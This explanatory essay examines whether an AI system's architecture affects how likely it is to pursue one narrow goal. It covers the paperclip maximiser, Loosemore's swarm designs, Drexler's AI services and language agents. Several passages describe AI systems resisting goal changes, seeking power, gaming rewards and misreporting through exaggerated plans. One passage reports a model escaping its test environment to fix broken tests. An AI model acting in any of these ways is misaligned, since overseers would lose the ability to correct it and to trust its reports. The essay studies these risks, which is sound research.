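# Whether architecture affects the likelihood of single-minded goal pursuit in AI systems

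## What single-minded goal pursuit means, and what counts as architecture

An AI system pursues a goal single-mindedly when it sacrifices everything else to get more of one narrow objective, no matter how much it already has. Philosophers and AI researchers have worried since at least the early 2000s that a very capable system might behave this way and do enormous harm. They disagree about how much the danger depends on architecture, meaning how engineers build the system. In a monolithic system, one model or decision process chooses all the actions. In a distributed system, many interacting parts jointly produce each decision, and no part determines it alone. Some writers expect distributed systems to be less prone to single-minded pursuit.

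### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known illustration of the danger in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He described a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers mean well but get its goal system wrong. Without malice or malfunction, the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It resists any attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips.

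Capping the number of paperclips might not fix the problem, as Bostrom (2012) explained in *The Superintelligent Will*. Suppose the system's utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the system prefers it, gives a positive score only to outcomes in which 32 paperclips exist. The system picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. After making 32 clips, it still cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Checking again makes success slightly more probable than stopping would, so the system keeps checking and gathers resources for further checks.

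Suppose success is worth 1, the system starts out 99% sure it has succeeded, and each check (with any repair that follows) removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.009 to expected utility and the second adds 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so a system with nothing better to do keeps checking. If it could instead gain 0.001 by spending its time on something else, it would stop after one check. Bostrom's condition was that no alternative action has a higher expected utility, and a system with a single goal may never have such an alternative.

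A time limit, unlike the cap, can end a system's reason to keep acting. If the goal is to have 32 paperclips at noon, nothing the system does after noon can affect its success. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made the broader point that only goals about the distant future give a system much reason to remake the world. A chess player who mainly wants to win today's game gains nothing by leaving the board while the clock is running to raise money for better training.

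### Two claims behind the story

Bostrom's scenario assumes that a highly intelligent agent need not have sensible goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so an agent could be extremely intelligent and still have the final goal of counting grains of sand. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom noted that it does not tell us how easily engineers could give a system a particular goal. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that the thesis fails for language models, the text-predicting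 neural networks used in today's chatbots. He argues that they absorb values along with facts from human writing, so a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. He puts the probability at zero, which is surely too confident. Even if he is right about language models, the thesis still holds as a claim about what is possible, but it is less relevant to the systems people actually build.

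The other claim, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, explains how a harmless-sounding goal could end in disaster. Bostrom argues that certain intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a theorem-proving system, which could spend money on research assistants or computing equipment. They also note exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing. Bostrom also made an exception for agents facing rivals of similar power, because competition complicates their reasons for expansion in ways he thought nobody yet understood.

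Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a gap in this reasoning. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, much less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no such reason to hold back. Much of the paperclip story's force therefore comes from assuming that the agent is single-minded, which the two theses do not establish.

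### Having goals, having coherent goals, having one narrow goal

People discussing AI risk often conflate these three properties, but a system can have goals without being coherent, and can be coherent without being narrow.

It is hard to tell whether an AI system has a goal at all. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established way to attribute goals to AI agents reliably. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate small grid mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards it. An observer could describe this as one goal plus a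 distraction, or as two goals of unequal strength. Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent may miss a target it is pursuing if the task is too hard. The researchers therefore also examined the network's internal activity, from which they could decode a rough map of the maze and some of the planned moves.

Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of preferences. In Grace's example of incoherence, an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. No numbers assigned to the four fruits can fit these preferences, and rating oranges and pears equally would still leave them circular. Grace uses the name "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards goals without maximising any utility function. She notes that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent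 to some degree. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge list of if-then reflexes. It might tidy reliably for years without ever looking for a strange new way to make the house tidier or tending to rebuild itself as a better maximiser. Coherence theorems, which link consistent choice to maximising a utility function, give some theorists a reason to expect capable systems to become less like this robot.

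Narrowness is also distinct from coherence. A person who weighs family, health and work consistently is coherent but far from being a paperclip maximiser. In 2003, Bostrom drew a related contrast between humans, who have competing drives and no obvious top goal, and a machine with an explicit goal structure and one goal at the top. He recommended the machine design for safety, arguing that a superintelligence whose top goal was friendliness would have reason to keep that goal, though the argument might not apply to minds like ours. The paperclip maximiser in the same paper also has this design.

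In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the assumption that present models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He argues that they inherit a wide variety of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He does expect models to become more coherent over long stretches as they take on longer tasks, and he thinks some of their misbehaviour will be focused and persistent. These views are compatible, because a system can become more coherent while still pursuing a broad set of things.

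### Why the shape of the utility function matters

A system with two goals can still behave as if it had one. Suppose it must divide ten units of some resource between two goods, *a* and *b*, and suppose its utility function is

U = 1.1*a* + *b*.

Since *b* = 10 − *a*, this equals 10 + 0.1*a*, which rises until *a* reaches 10. The system therefore puts all ten units into *a* and none into *b*, although a unit of *b* is worth almost as much. Even a weight of 1.0001 on *a* would have the same effect, because in a linear function the tenth unit of a good adds as much as the first.

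Now keep the weights and change the shape:

U = 1.1 ln(1 + *a*) + ln(1 + *b*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The function is now concave, which means that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. The best split is the one at which a little more of either good would add the same amount, so

1.1 / (1 + *a*) = 1 / (1 + *b*).

Together with *a* + *b* = 10, this gives *a* ≈ 5.3 and *b* ≈ 4.7. The weight on *a* would have to rise from 1.1 to 11 to reduce *b* to zero. Both functions contain the same two goals, but only the linear one produces fixation.

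Concavity protects the goods in a function only from one another. If the function includes just one good, as ln(1 + *a*) does, all ten units go to *a*. A good that the function leaves out gets nothing, however large the supply. The concave system with two goods also never has enough in total: it would split 1,000 units about 524 to 476, and it would still score higher with 2,000. Bostrom similarly thought that expansion into space could remain worthwhile under steeply declining returns if each further step required few enough resources.

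Whether a system with many parts chooses differently from a single linear maximiser depends on how it combines the parts' judgements. Suppose each of ten parts scores every option with its own linear function, and the system takes the option with the highest total. A sum of linear functions is itself linear, so the system chooses exactly as one linear maximiser would. If each part could instead veto any option that provided none of what it measures, the system would choose differently.

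### Four levels of architecture

Architecture can mean a design choice at any of four levels. The lowest is the neural network itself. Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the transformer, a design in which a mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one.

A program around the network determines when the model runs, what text it receives and what happens to its answer. In the maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues, a simple program turned the grid into text and had the model choose one move at a time. Coding assistants work in a similar loop, editing files and running tests. A program of this kind that keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as readable text is a language agent. Auto-GPT, which added internet access and other abilities to ChatGPT, was an early attempt to give a model this kind of goal-pursuing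 structure.

At the team level, a multi-agent system consists of several agents that communicate and act towards a shared goal or separate ones. For example, a lead agent may divide a software job among other agents that write, test and review the code. The level above the team is the population of separate systems that different owners run for different purposes, such as the assistants of competing companies.

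A system can be distributed at one level and monolithic at another. Ten agents that run on the same model are a distributed team, but they share one network, and any flaw in it is present in all ten. Amodei notes that AI developers share training and alignment techniques that may fail in correlated ways, and that all AI systems may descend from a very small number of base models. He gives these as reasons to doubt some people's hope that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as humans do. Anyone who says that distributed AI is safer therefore needs to specify the level at which it is distributed.

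### Two ways for training to go wrong

Modern AI systems acquire goals through training rather than from engineers writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, the system attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more reward in future. The goal that the trained system actually pursues, called its learned goal, may differ from the one its designers intended.

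Reward misspecification means rewarding something other than what the designers wanted. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to win a boat-racing video game but received reward for in-game points, so it steered in circles collecting points indefinitely instead of winning the race. Thorstad mentions an agent that was meant to keep tomatoes watered but whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Goal misgeneralisation means that a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct. For example, an agent that had learned to collect shields against monsters kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

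Neither error has to produce a narrow goal. In Thorstad's example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not single-minded. The kind of training may affect whether a system becomes single-minded. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models behave in broadly human ways because they imitate human text. Reasoning models are then trained further, with rewards for correct answers to hard problems in fields such as mathematics, and this could push them back towards the alien style of a game-playing program.

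There are four positions on where fixation comes from. One is that a mind whose decisions emerge from many competing parts will not fixate, because no single objective can override all the others. Another is that if people give each task to a limited system with a bounded job, no system has an open-ended goal to pursue. A third is that narrow goals come from errors in training and can arise in any architecture. Finally, some theorists expect competent systems to end up acting as one agent with one set of preferences, however many parts their builders gave them.

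## The view that distributed minds do not fixate on one goal

Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York State, made the most detailed case for this view in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He argued that the well-known disaster stories all describe one kind of machine, that nobody has come close to building it, and that a mind organised more like a brain would not behave as the machines in those stories do.

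The title refers to a scenario the psychologist Gary Marcus described in the *New Yorker* in 2012, in which a computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore grouped this with two other stories. In one, an AI that values smiles fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The other is the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 prediction that goal-driven systems will seize resources without regard for anyone's safety unless designers take special precautions.

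### Two designs for a mind

Loosemore called the machine in these stories a Canonical Logical AI. Its knowledge consists of symbols that each stand for something identifiable in the world, and logical rules combine the symbols into statements with some degree of truth. Its goals are statements in the same language, such as "maximise human happiness", and a planner breaks them into subgoals. The machine scores possible states of the world and acts to maximise expected utility. It may use neural networks for some tasks, such as image processing, but its core is logical.

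His alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, consists of many small units, most of which need not stand for anything a person could name. The connections between units act as weak constraints, which favour some combinations of activity over others but don't all have to be satisfied. The units adjust to one another in parallel until the whole network settles, which is the "relaxation" in the name. Loosemore took this mechanism from connectionism, the neural-network research of the 1980s, and proposed that motivation would work the same way as thought. Such a system might compute a utility somewhere, but that number would not be central to its behaviour. Its motives would depend on a great deal of context, so no single badly worded goal could ruin the whole system.

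A very small network shows how this could work. One unit stands for an action, such as putting everyone on the drip. A goal unit for human happiness pushes towards the action with a weight of 3. Five context units push against it with a weight of 1 each. They might register that people have refused, that the plan requires force, that it would end their friendships, that the programmers are alarmed, and that few people would call the result happiness. The action goes ahead only if the total input is above zero. With every unit active, the total is

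3 − 5 = −2,

so the network blocks the action. No context unit could have done this alone, since 3 − 1 is still positive.

Now suppose further training raises the goal weight to 6. The total becomes 6 − 5 = +1, and the action goes ahead. The network has as many parts as before, and all five objections are still active. Leaving the goal weight at 3 and halving the context weights would also let the action go ahead, because 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. Whether the network fixates therefore depends on its weights as well as its layout.

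Having many constraints does protect against independent errors. Suppose each context unit has a one-in-ten chance of failing to inhibit the action. With the original weights, the action goes ahead if at least three of the five units fail, which happens about 0.9% of the time if the failures are independent. In a network ten times larger, with a goal weight of 30 and 50 context units, at least 21 units would have to fail, which has a chance of about four in a billion. But if one flaw in training could disable all the context units together, and had a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the larger network would be no safer than the smaller one. Units that learn from the same data may well share such flaws.

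### Zero against seven billion

Loosemore also counted the working examples of each design. He found no logical AIs with human-level general intelligence, and about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, because he classed humans as that type. He thought it absurd to call any behaviour of human-level logical AIs "inevitable" when none existed.

In a longer version of the essay, however, Loosemore acknowledged that nobody had built a complete swarm relaxation AI either, so neither architecture had a working example. People do show that a mind can be generally intelligent without pursuing one goal at the expense of everything else, but their neural organisation may not be the only reason. Kaj Sotala, who had argued for the dangers that Loosemore dismissed, suggests two other reasons in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015). Many people may behave decently partly because others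 can hold them to account, and human values may depend on human needs, such as food and warmth, which an AI would not share. An artificial swarm with great power and no such needs might therefore behave differently from people.

### A machine that never doubts its conclusions

Loosemore's central argument is that the logical machine in the stories contradicts itself. When the programmers object to the dopamine plan, the machine carries on anyway. He takes this to mean that its designers built in a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which no evidence can make the machine consider that its reasoning went wrong once it has reached a conclusion. Yet a superintelligence would know that its abstract symbols have blurry meanings, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short, which can change the answer. It would therefore be acting as if it were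 infallible while knowing that it was not.

Loosemore concluded that a machine that could ignore such a contradiction would have made similar blunders throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. He also concluded that a machine that noticed the contradiction would want a new design that took more context into account, and would end up turning itself into a swarm relaxation system. He saw logical systems and swarm relaxation systems as two ends of a continuum, because engineers already add sanity checks to logical systems, and a swarm relaxation system works entirely through such checks. He also expected the redesigned machine to give final authority to code that checks plans against its designers' intentions. That fits poorly with weak constraints, since such a check could veto any plan on its own.

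A system can fixate on a goal without treating itself as infallible. Bostrom's machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips fixates because it doubts its count, which contradicts Loosemore's claim that only a doctrine of infallibility could make a system so single-minded. The machine can doubt all its beliefs about the world without doubting its goal, because the goal is not one of those beliefs.

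Whether the programmers' protest should stop the dopamine plan depends on the machine's goal. The protest is strong evidence that the plan is wrong if the goal is to bring about whatever the programmers meant by happiness. But if the goal is to raise dopamine levels in human brains, the protest is almost no evidence about whether the plan will succeed. The machine could then treat its reasoning as fallible and still go ahead without contradicting itself.

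Loosemore's best answer is that the designers in these stories tried hard to make a friendly machine, so they would surely tell it to check with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, had replied that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might do so most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do this before asking their permission. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that efficiency was the machine's top priority, when designers could easily rank it much lower. This is a fair criticism of that particular story, but it assumes that the designers can make the machine treat the check as a real constraint rather than another score to maximise.

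### The dispute over smiling faces

Loosemore's argument built on an older dispute. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, and whether it would fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that this required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Loosemore found this objection quite reasonable.

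In *Re*, an emailed reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished telling pictures apart from sorting them into the categories a person has in mind. Any computer can do the first by comparing pixels. The second is harder because nothing in a picture marks it as a good or bad example. Suppose the training data labels three human smiles as positive, and various dogs, cats and boats as negative. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit these examples, and give different results only when the system meets a tiny smiley, which was not in the data. More computing power would not determine which rule the system learns. Yudkowsky wrote that even a neural network the size of a planet could wrongly classify the smiley as positive if it learned from the same examples.

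In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calculated how many rules could classify black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule answers yes or no for each image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. No realistic set of examples could eliminate all but one. Which of the remaining rules the system learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

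Hibbard expected a superintelligence to recognize human expressions more accurately than a person could. By his 2004 proposal, he had dropped the idea of fixing that recognition in advance. Instead, people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness as it learned. Yudkowsky replied that this moved the problem to what counts as agreement. Sotala gave some support to Hibbard's optimism about recognition in 2015, noting that a learning algorithm with a fairly simple language task, such as judging whether sentences are valid, picks up much of the structure of human concepts as a side effect.

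In Yudkowsky's example, the error occurs in a neural network, which is already a distributed system. Loosemore could still call the whole machine a Canonical Logical AI, because it feeds the network's output to a maximiser that looks for whatever scores highest. In a swarm relaxation system, a plan to fill the galaxy with smileys would also have to outweigh the other considerations the system had learned. Removing the maximiser might therefore help even if the network still misclassified smileys. *Magical Categories* also points out that perfect recognition would not be enough, because a maximiser with exactly the right concept of a human smile could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

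### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

Sotala came to agree with part of Loosemore's argument, that a machine that misunderstood "make people happy" as badly as the one in the dopamine story would also misunderstand simpler requests. It might write a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one, and its makers would notice such mistakes long before it became powerful.

Rob Bensinger replies in "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" that a superintelligence could know exactly what its makers wanted and still have a different goal. They could not rely on its later intelligence to correct this, because they have to shape its motivation while it is still too simple to understand what they mean. By the time it could understand their mistake, it might not want to fix it.

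Early tests could miss such a mismatch. A weak machine that values smiles can get them only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its makers hope. A contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) points out that this early success would look like experimental proof that the method works. Sotala gives a human parallel in an acquaintance with strong psychopathic traits, who had believed until a fairly late age that people cried only as a tactic to win sympathy, yet had been socially successful and even charismatic. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how someone can behave acceptably with a very different understanding of what others feel.

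Bensinger's distinction is easiest to see in a logical AI, where knowledge and goals are separate components. The separation is less natural in Loosemore's design, because the same units could both register that people have refused and push against the plan. The small network shows that units can still register a refusal without pushing against the plan. If training reduced the weights from the five context units to zero, all five would still be active and the network would still register every objection, but the units would not affect what it did.

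### Whether intelligence shapes goals in practice

The AI developer Ben Goertzel accepts that knowing and caring may be separable in principle, but doubts that they would separate in practice. He debated the point with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute where Yudkowsky worked, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, Goertzel proposed an interdependency thesis, which holds that in the actual world a system's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. One of his examples was a machine that cares only about calculating the digits of pi. The task may not need a superintelligence, so he expected that a superintelligence built to do it would very likely lose that goal and acquire a less idiotic one.

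Muehlhauser asked why a machine would decide that its own goal was stupid, when abandoning the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Goertzel replied that optimisation might be a poor description of what a superhuman mind does. A commenter objected to his example of pi, since some people happily devote their lives to it. These people show that an intelligent mind can find a narrow subject endlessly interesting, though few of them would give up everything else to calculate more digits.

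Goertzel (2015) developed the argument further in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book of that name. He argued that the AI systems people build will start from designs that people chose and grow through contact with people and the physical world, so they will not be random picks from the space of all possible minds. He thought that disastrously literal readings of a goal were mainly a problem for systems with explicit utility functions. He conceded that a system that absorbed human values through interaction might still learn the wrong lessons, but argued that it would not have a short formula to take literally.

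Goertzel drew on the idea of open-ended intelligence from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, then researchers at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which a distributed population of varied agents becomes increasingly coordinated, with no goal set in advance. Their examples include brains, beehives and human societies. Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". Goertzel compared this to child development, in which children come to care about different things as well as getting better at what they already do. On his account, a machine that kept its original goal forever would not develop in this sense.

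A system that keeps revising its goals is unlikely to make paperclips forever, but it could still end up with goals that are bad for people. Goertzel thinks that a self-modifying AI would probably abandon its original goals. He hopes that good teaching will guide how they change, and has predicted that an AI which learns human values consistently as it grows to human-level intelligence will very likely hold them. Sotala doubts that this determines what the AI will value afterwards, because there may be several ways to extend those values that fit the same lessons. For example, an AI that never eats might come to value cows' lives as highly as human ones much sooner than people would.

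Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* examines the view that a superintelligence must have morally adequate goals. Goertzel's thesis is weaker because it requires only a strong tendency, but he has little evidence of how strong that tendency is. In 2012 he admitted that his faith in OpenCog, his own AI project, rested on an intuition he could not fully justify, and he thought the same was true of his opponents' fears.

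### A settling network also minimises something

Another reply to Loosemore is that a network of weak constraints can itself be an optimiser. Let *a* be 1 if the action in the small network goes ahead and 0 if it does not. With the other units fixed, the network's energy, a measure of how badly its state violates the constraints, is

*E* = −*a* × (total input to the action).

The network settles where its energy, *E*, is lowest. With the original weights, the total input is −2, so *E* = 2*a* and the network settles at *a* = 0. With the goal weight at 6, the total input is +1, so *E* = −*a* and the network settles at *a* = 1.

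Larger networks behave similarly if each connection has the same weight in both directions and the units update one at a time. Switching on a unit whose total input is 2 lowers the energy by 2, as does switching off a unit whose total input is −2. No update raises the energy, so it falls until no single switch can lower it further. A network with no explicit utility function may therefore still minimise a single number.

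Minimising energy means reducing conflict inside the network, which is different from maximising paperclips. Once the network reaches a low point, it stops changing until its input changes. The danger comes from what the low-energy states make the system do. If the weights favour acquiring more resources in every situation, the network can repeatedly settle on acquiring more, even though each episode of settling ends.

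Diminishing returns on every good do not guarantee a fairly even split either. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 discussion of Amodei's essay, argued that a complex utility function can still devote nearly everything to one of its terms. This can happen when each term levels off at a different rate. Suppose a system divides resources between two goods according to

*U* = (1 − e^(−*a*)) + *b*/(1 + *b*),

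where *a* and *b* are now the amounts of each good. Both terms level off at 1, but the second does so more slowly. Out of 10 units, the best split gives about 6.1 to *b*. Out of 1,000, it gives *b* about 986. The other good still gets about 14 units, which brings its term to within roughly a millionth of its maximum, so the system has hardly sacrificed it.

### Networks that researchers can now test

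Loosemore complained that hardly anyone at the time was studying whether swarm relaxation could serve as the design for a whole AI. Today's language models fit part of his description. Their knowledge is spread across many numerical weights, and they have no explicit utility function that scores states of the world. They also interpret everyday requests in context, which he expected of distributed networks but not of logical machines. They fit the "relaxation" part less well, because a standard transformer produces each piece of text by passing its input through a fixed series of layers, rather than running until its units settle into agreement.

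*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that training on vast amounts of human writing plausibly gives language models humanlike concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early on. It adds that a system can understand such concepts without being motivated by them, so Bensinger's objection still applies.

Researchers can now test whether these networks fixate, which Loosemore and his critics could only argue about. If distributed organisation were enough to prevent fixation, a language model should not fixate, whatever its training rewarded. If the weights matter more, as they do in the small network, the same architecture should fixate after some kinds of training but not others.

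## The view that dividing work among limited systems prevents fixation

A badly trained network may do little harm if people only give it small jobs with a clear end. The safeguard then lies in how people divide the work rather than in the network. Two proposals aim for general ability without an agent that has an open-ended goal. Eric Drexler would replace the single agent with a large collection of specialised services. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini would keep an agent but store its goal as a sentence that anyone can read.

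### Services in place of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a document or checking the design of a bridge. The collection of services is comprehensive because it includes services that develop new ones. When people want something that no existing system can do, these development services build and test a system that can. The whole collection could then match a general agent, although no single system would need to be general.

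Each service performs a bounded task, with limited scope, duration and resources. A translation system turns one text into another and is then finished. It may need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering to translate well, but that knowledge gives it no reason to gather resources or stay switched on. Drexler based this point on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which allows a very intelligent system to have no goal beyond translating one sentence.

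A bound on time or resources protects people only if it is part of the system's goal. If engineers planned to switch off Bostrom's paperclip-checking machine after an hour, it would have a reason to stop them, but a system whose goal is to do the best it can within the hour would have no such reason.

Drexler also argued that strong optimisation, which many people see as the source of the danger, can make a system safer. A race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that would slow it down. Developers who penalise computing time will similarly remove abilities that a task does not need, including the ability to make elaborate plans. This works only if the task is bounded and the developers also penalise side effects.

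In Drexler's model, the systems that learn are separate from the systems that act. Developers collect experience from many copies of a system, train a new version centrally, test it and release it as fixed software. This stops a service from drifting towards a new goal while it is in use, and lets developers test exactly what they release. However, a wrong goal that the service picked up in training would remain in the fixed software.

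Broad goals call for a further division, between planning, evaluation and action. Some researchers had worried that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that no single system needs to do the whole job. Some systems could propose experiments and others could criticise them, while people oversaw the spending and the clinical trials. He thought the systems would struggle to conspire if they were numerous and varied, had different information and kept no memory of earlier decisions. Critics running on the same model as the proposers would lack some of that variety.

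The way developers score a planner also affects what it recommends. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client carries it out and plan B is worth 7. Given honest descriptions, the client accepts plan A half the time and plan B nine times in ten. If the planner is scored on results, plan A has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and plan B has 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the planner recommends the worse plan. It could raise its expected score to 9 by exaggerating plan A's merits until the client accepted it nine times in ten. Drexler recommended scoring each plan on how well it would work if the client accepted it. Plan A then scores 10, plan B scores 7, and the planner gains nothing by exaggerating.

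### Pressure to join the pieces

Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, doubted that the services would stay separate. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he wrote that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave his own critique as an example of work that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update that impression as he went. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing.

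Developers could let training discover how to divide the work, and Ngo noted that this was already outperforming designs whose parts people had specified. But the developers might then have no idea what each part did. Ngo pointed out that if something could count as a service without having a known task, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and their combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

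Someone or something also has to combine the services. Ngo expected this to require an overseer that understood the world broadly and kept working for as long as its plans took. If the overseer acquired a goal of its own, it could use all the bounded services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they would disagree only about whether such an overseer could compete.

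Even a very simple overseer could make a collection of services pursue one goal single-mindedly, although none of the services does so itself. Suppose a scheduler repeatedly asks one service for a way to raise a factory's output by 1% and has another carry it out. Each job has a clear end, but the scheduler keeps assigning new ones without a stopping point and without weighing the downsides of further output.

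Since 2019, Ngo has proved closer than Drexler on how far developers would divide the work. In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, Ngo said he expected unified systems, whereas Drexler relied on modularity. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, but people now use the same language model to translate, write software and plan journeys. Drexler's separation of development from use has held up better, since companies still train a model, test it and release it as a fixed version.

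Gwern Branwen makes a more general economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that a tool AI, which only supplies information and leaves all action to people, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than an agent AI, which acts for itself and learns how to learn. For example, a program that only reads medical scans might lose out to one that can also order the test that would settle a doubtful case. This is a good reason to expect AI systems that act, but not to expect goals that never end. The program that orders the test still finishes its job once it reaches a diagnosis, and Drexler's services can include such agents.

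*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger claim that AI systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The model went beyond the limits of its job, but the job was finite, so this is weak evidence of an open-ended goal.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that even an honest planner might recommend an agent. The best plan makes good use of everything its owner has, and the AI itself is one of the owner's most useful resources, so the best plan may have the AI carry it out. Drexler's scoring rule would not prevent this, because such a plan might work best if the owner accepted it. The owner or an independent critic would have to reject the plan.

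Ngo expected people to give up that role. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep one and may give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler thought senior people would keep their authority, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options. His reply is more convincing for slow strategic choices than for the many quick decisions in an ordinary business, and he accepted that speed would favour AI control in areas such as financial trading.

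According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that the shareholder-value scenario was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler also acknowledged in his report that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that groups of services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He described a system with internet access that is rewarded when money flows into certain accounts and might crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices. His proposal therefore shows how people could avoid building a single-minded agent, but it does not stop anyone who wants to build one.

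### An agent with a written goal

The second proposal accepts that people will build agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, favour language agents, programs that call a language model in a loop. Suppose an agent's stored goal is to organise a Valentine's Day party. The program gives the model a description of the agent's surroundings and saves the model's summary as a belief. It then sends the model the goal and the most relevant beliefs and asks for a plan. It saves the plan and carries out the next step, which produces something new to observe, and the loop begins again.

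Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing list of memories. The model, GPT-3.5, rated the memories for importance, drew general conclusions from them and planned the resident's days. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. By the end of the day, the whole town was talking about his chances.

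Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect this design to avoid much reward misspecification, because the user states the goal in words instead of turning it into a reward formula. They contrast it with an experiment in which researchers tried to teach a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, so the robot learned to flip the brick over. A language agent told to put the red brick on the blue one would not count flipping it over as completing the task.

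They expect less goal misgeneralisation for a similar reason. In another experiment, an agent was trained to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. When there were more keys than it could use, it kept collecting them. A language agent can work out that spare keys open no chests. If two features always occur together in its surroundings, such as a colour and a shape, the user can tell it which one matters.

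These arguments concern whether the agent pursues the goal the user wrote, not whether that goal is modest. A user could write "make as much money as possible", and an agent that followed the instruction faithfully might pursue money single-mindedly. The user could add a constraint such as "do not harm humans", but someone has to think of it and want to include it.

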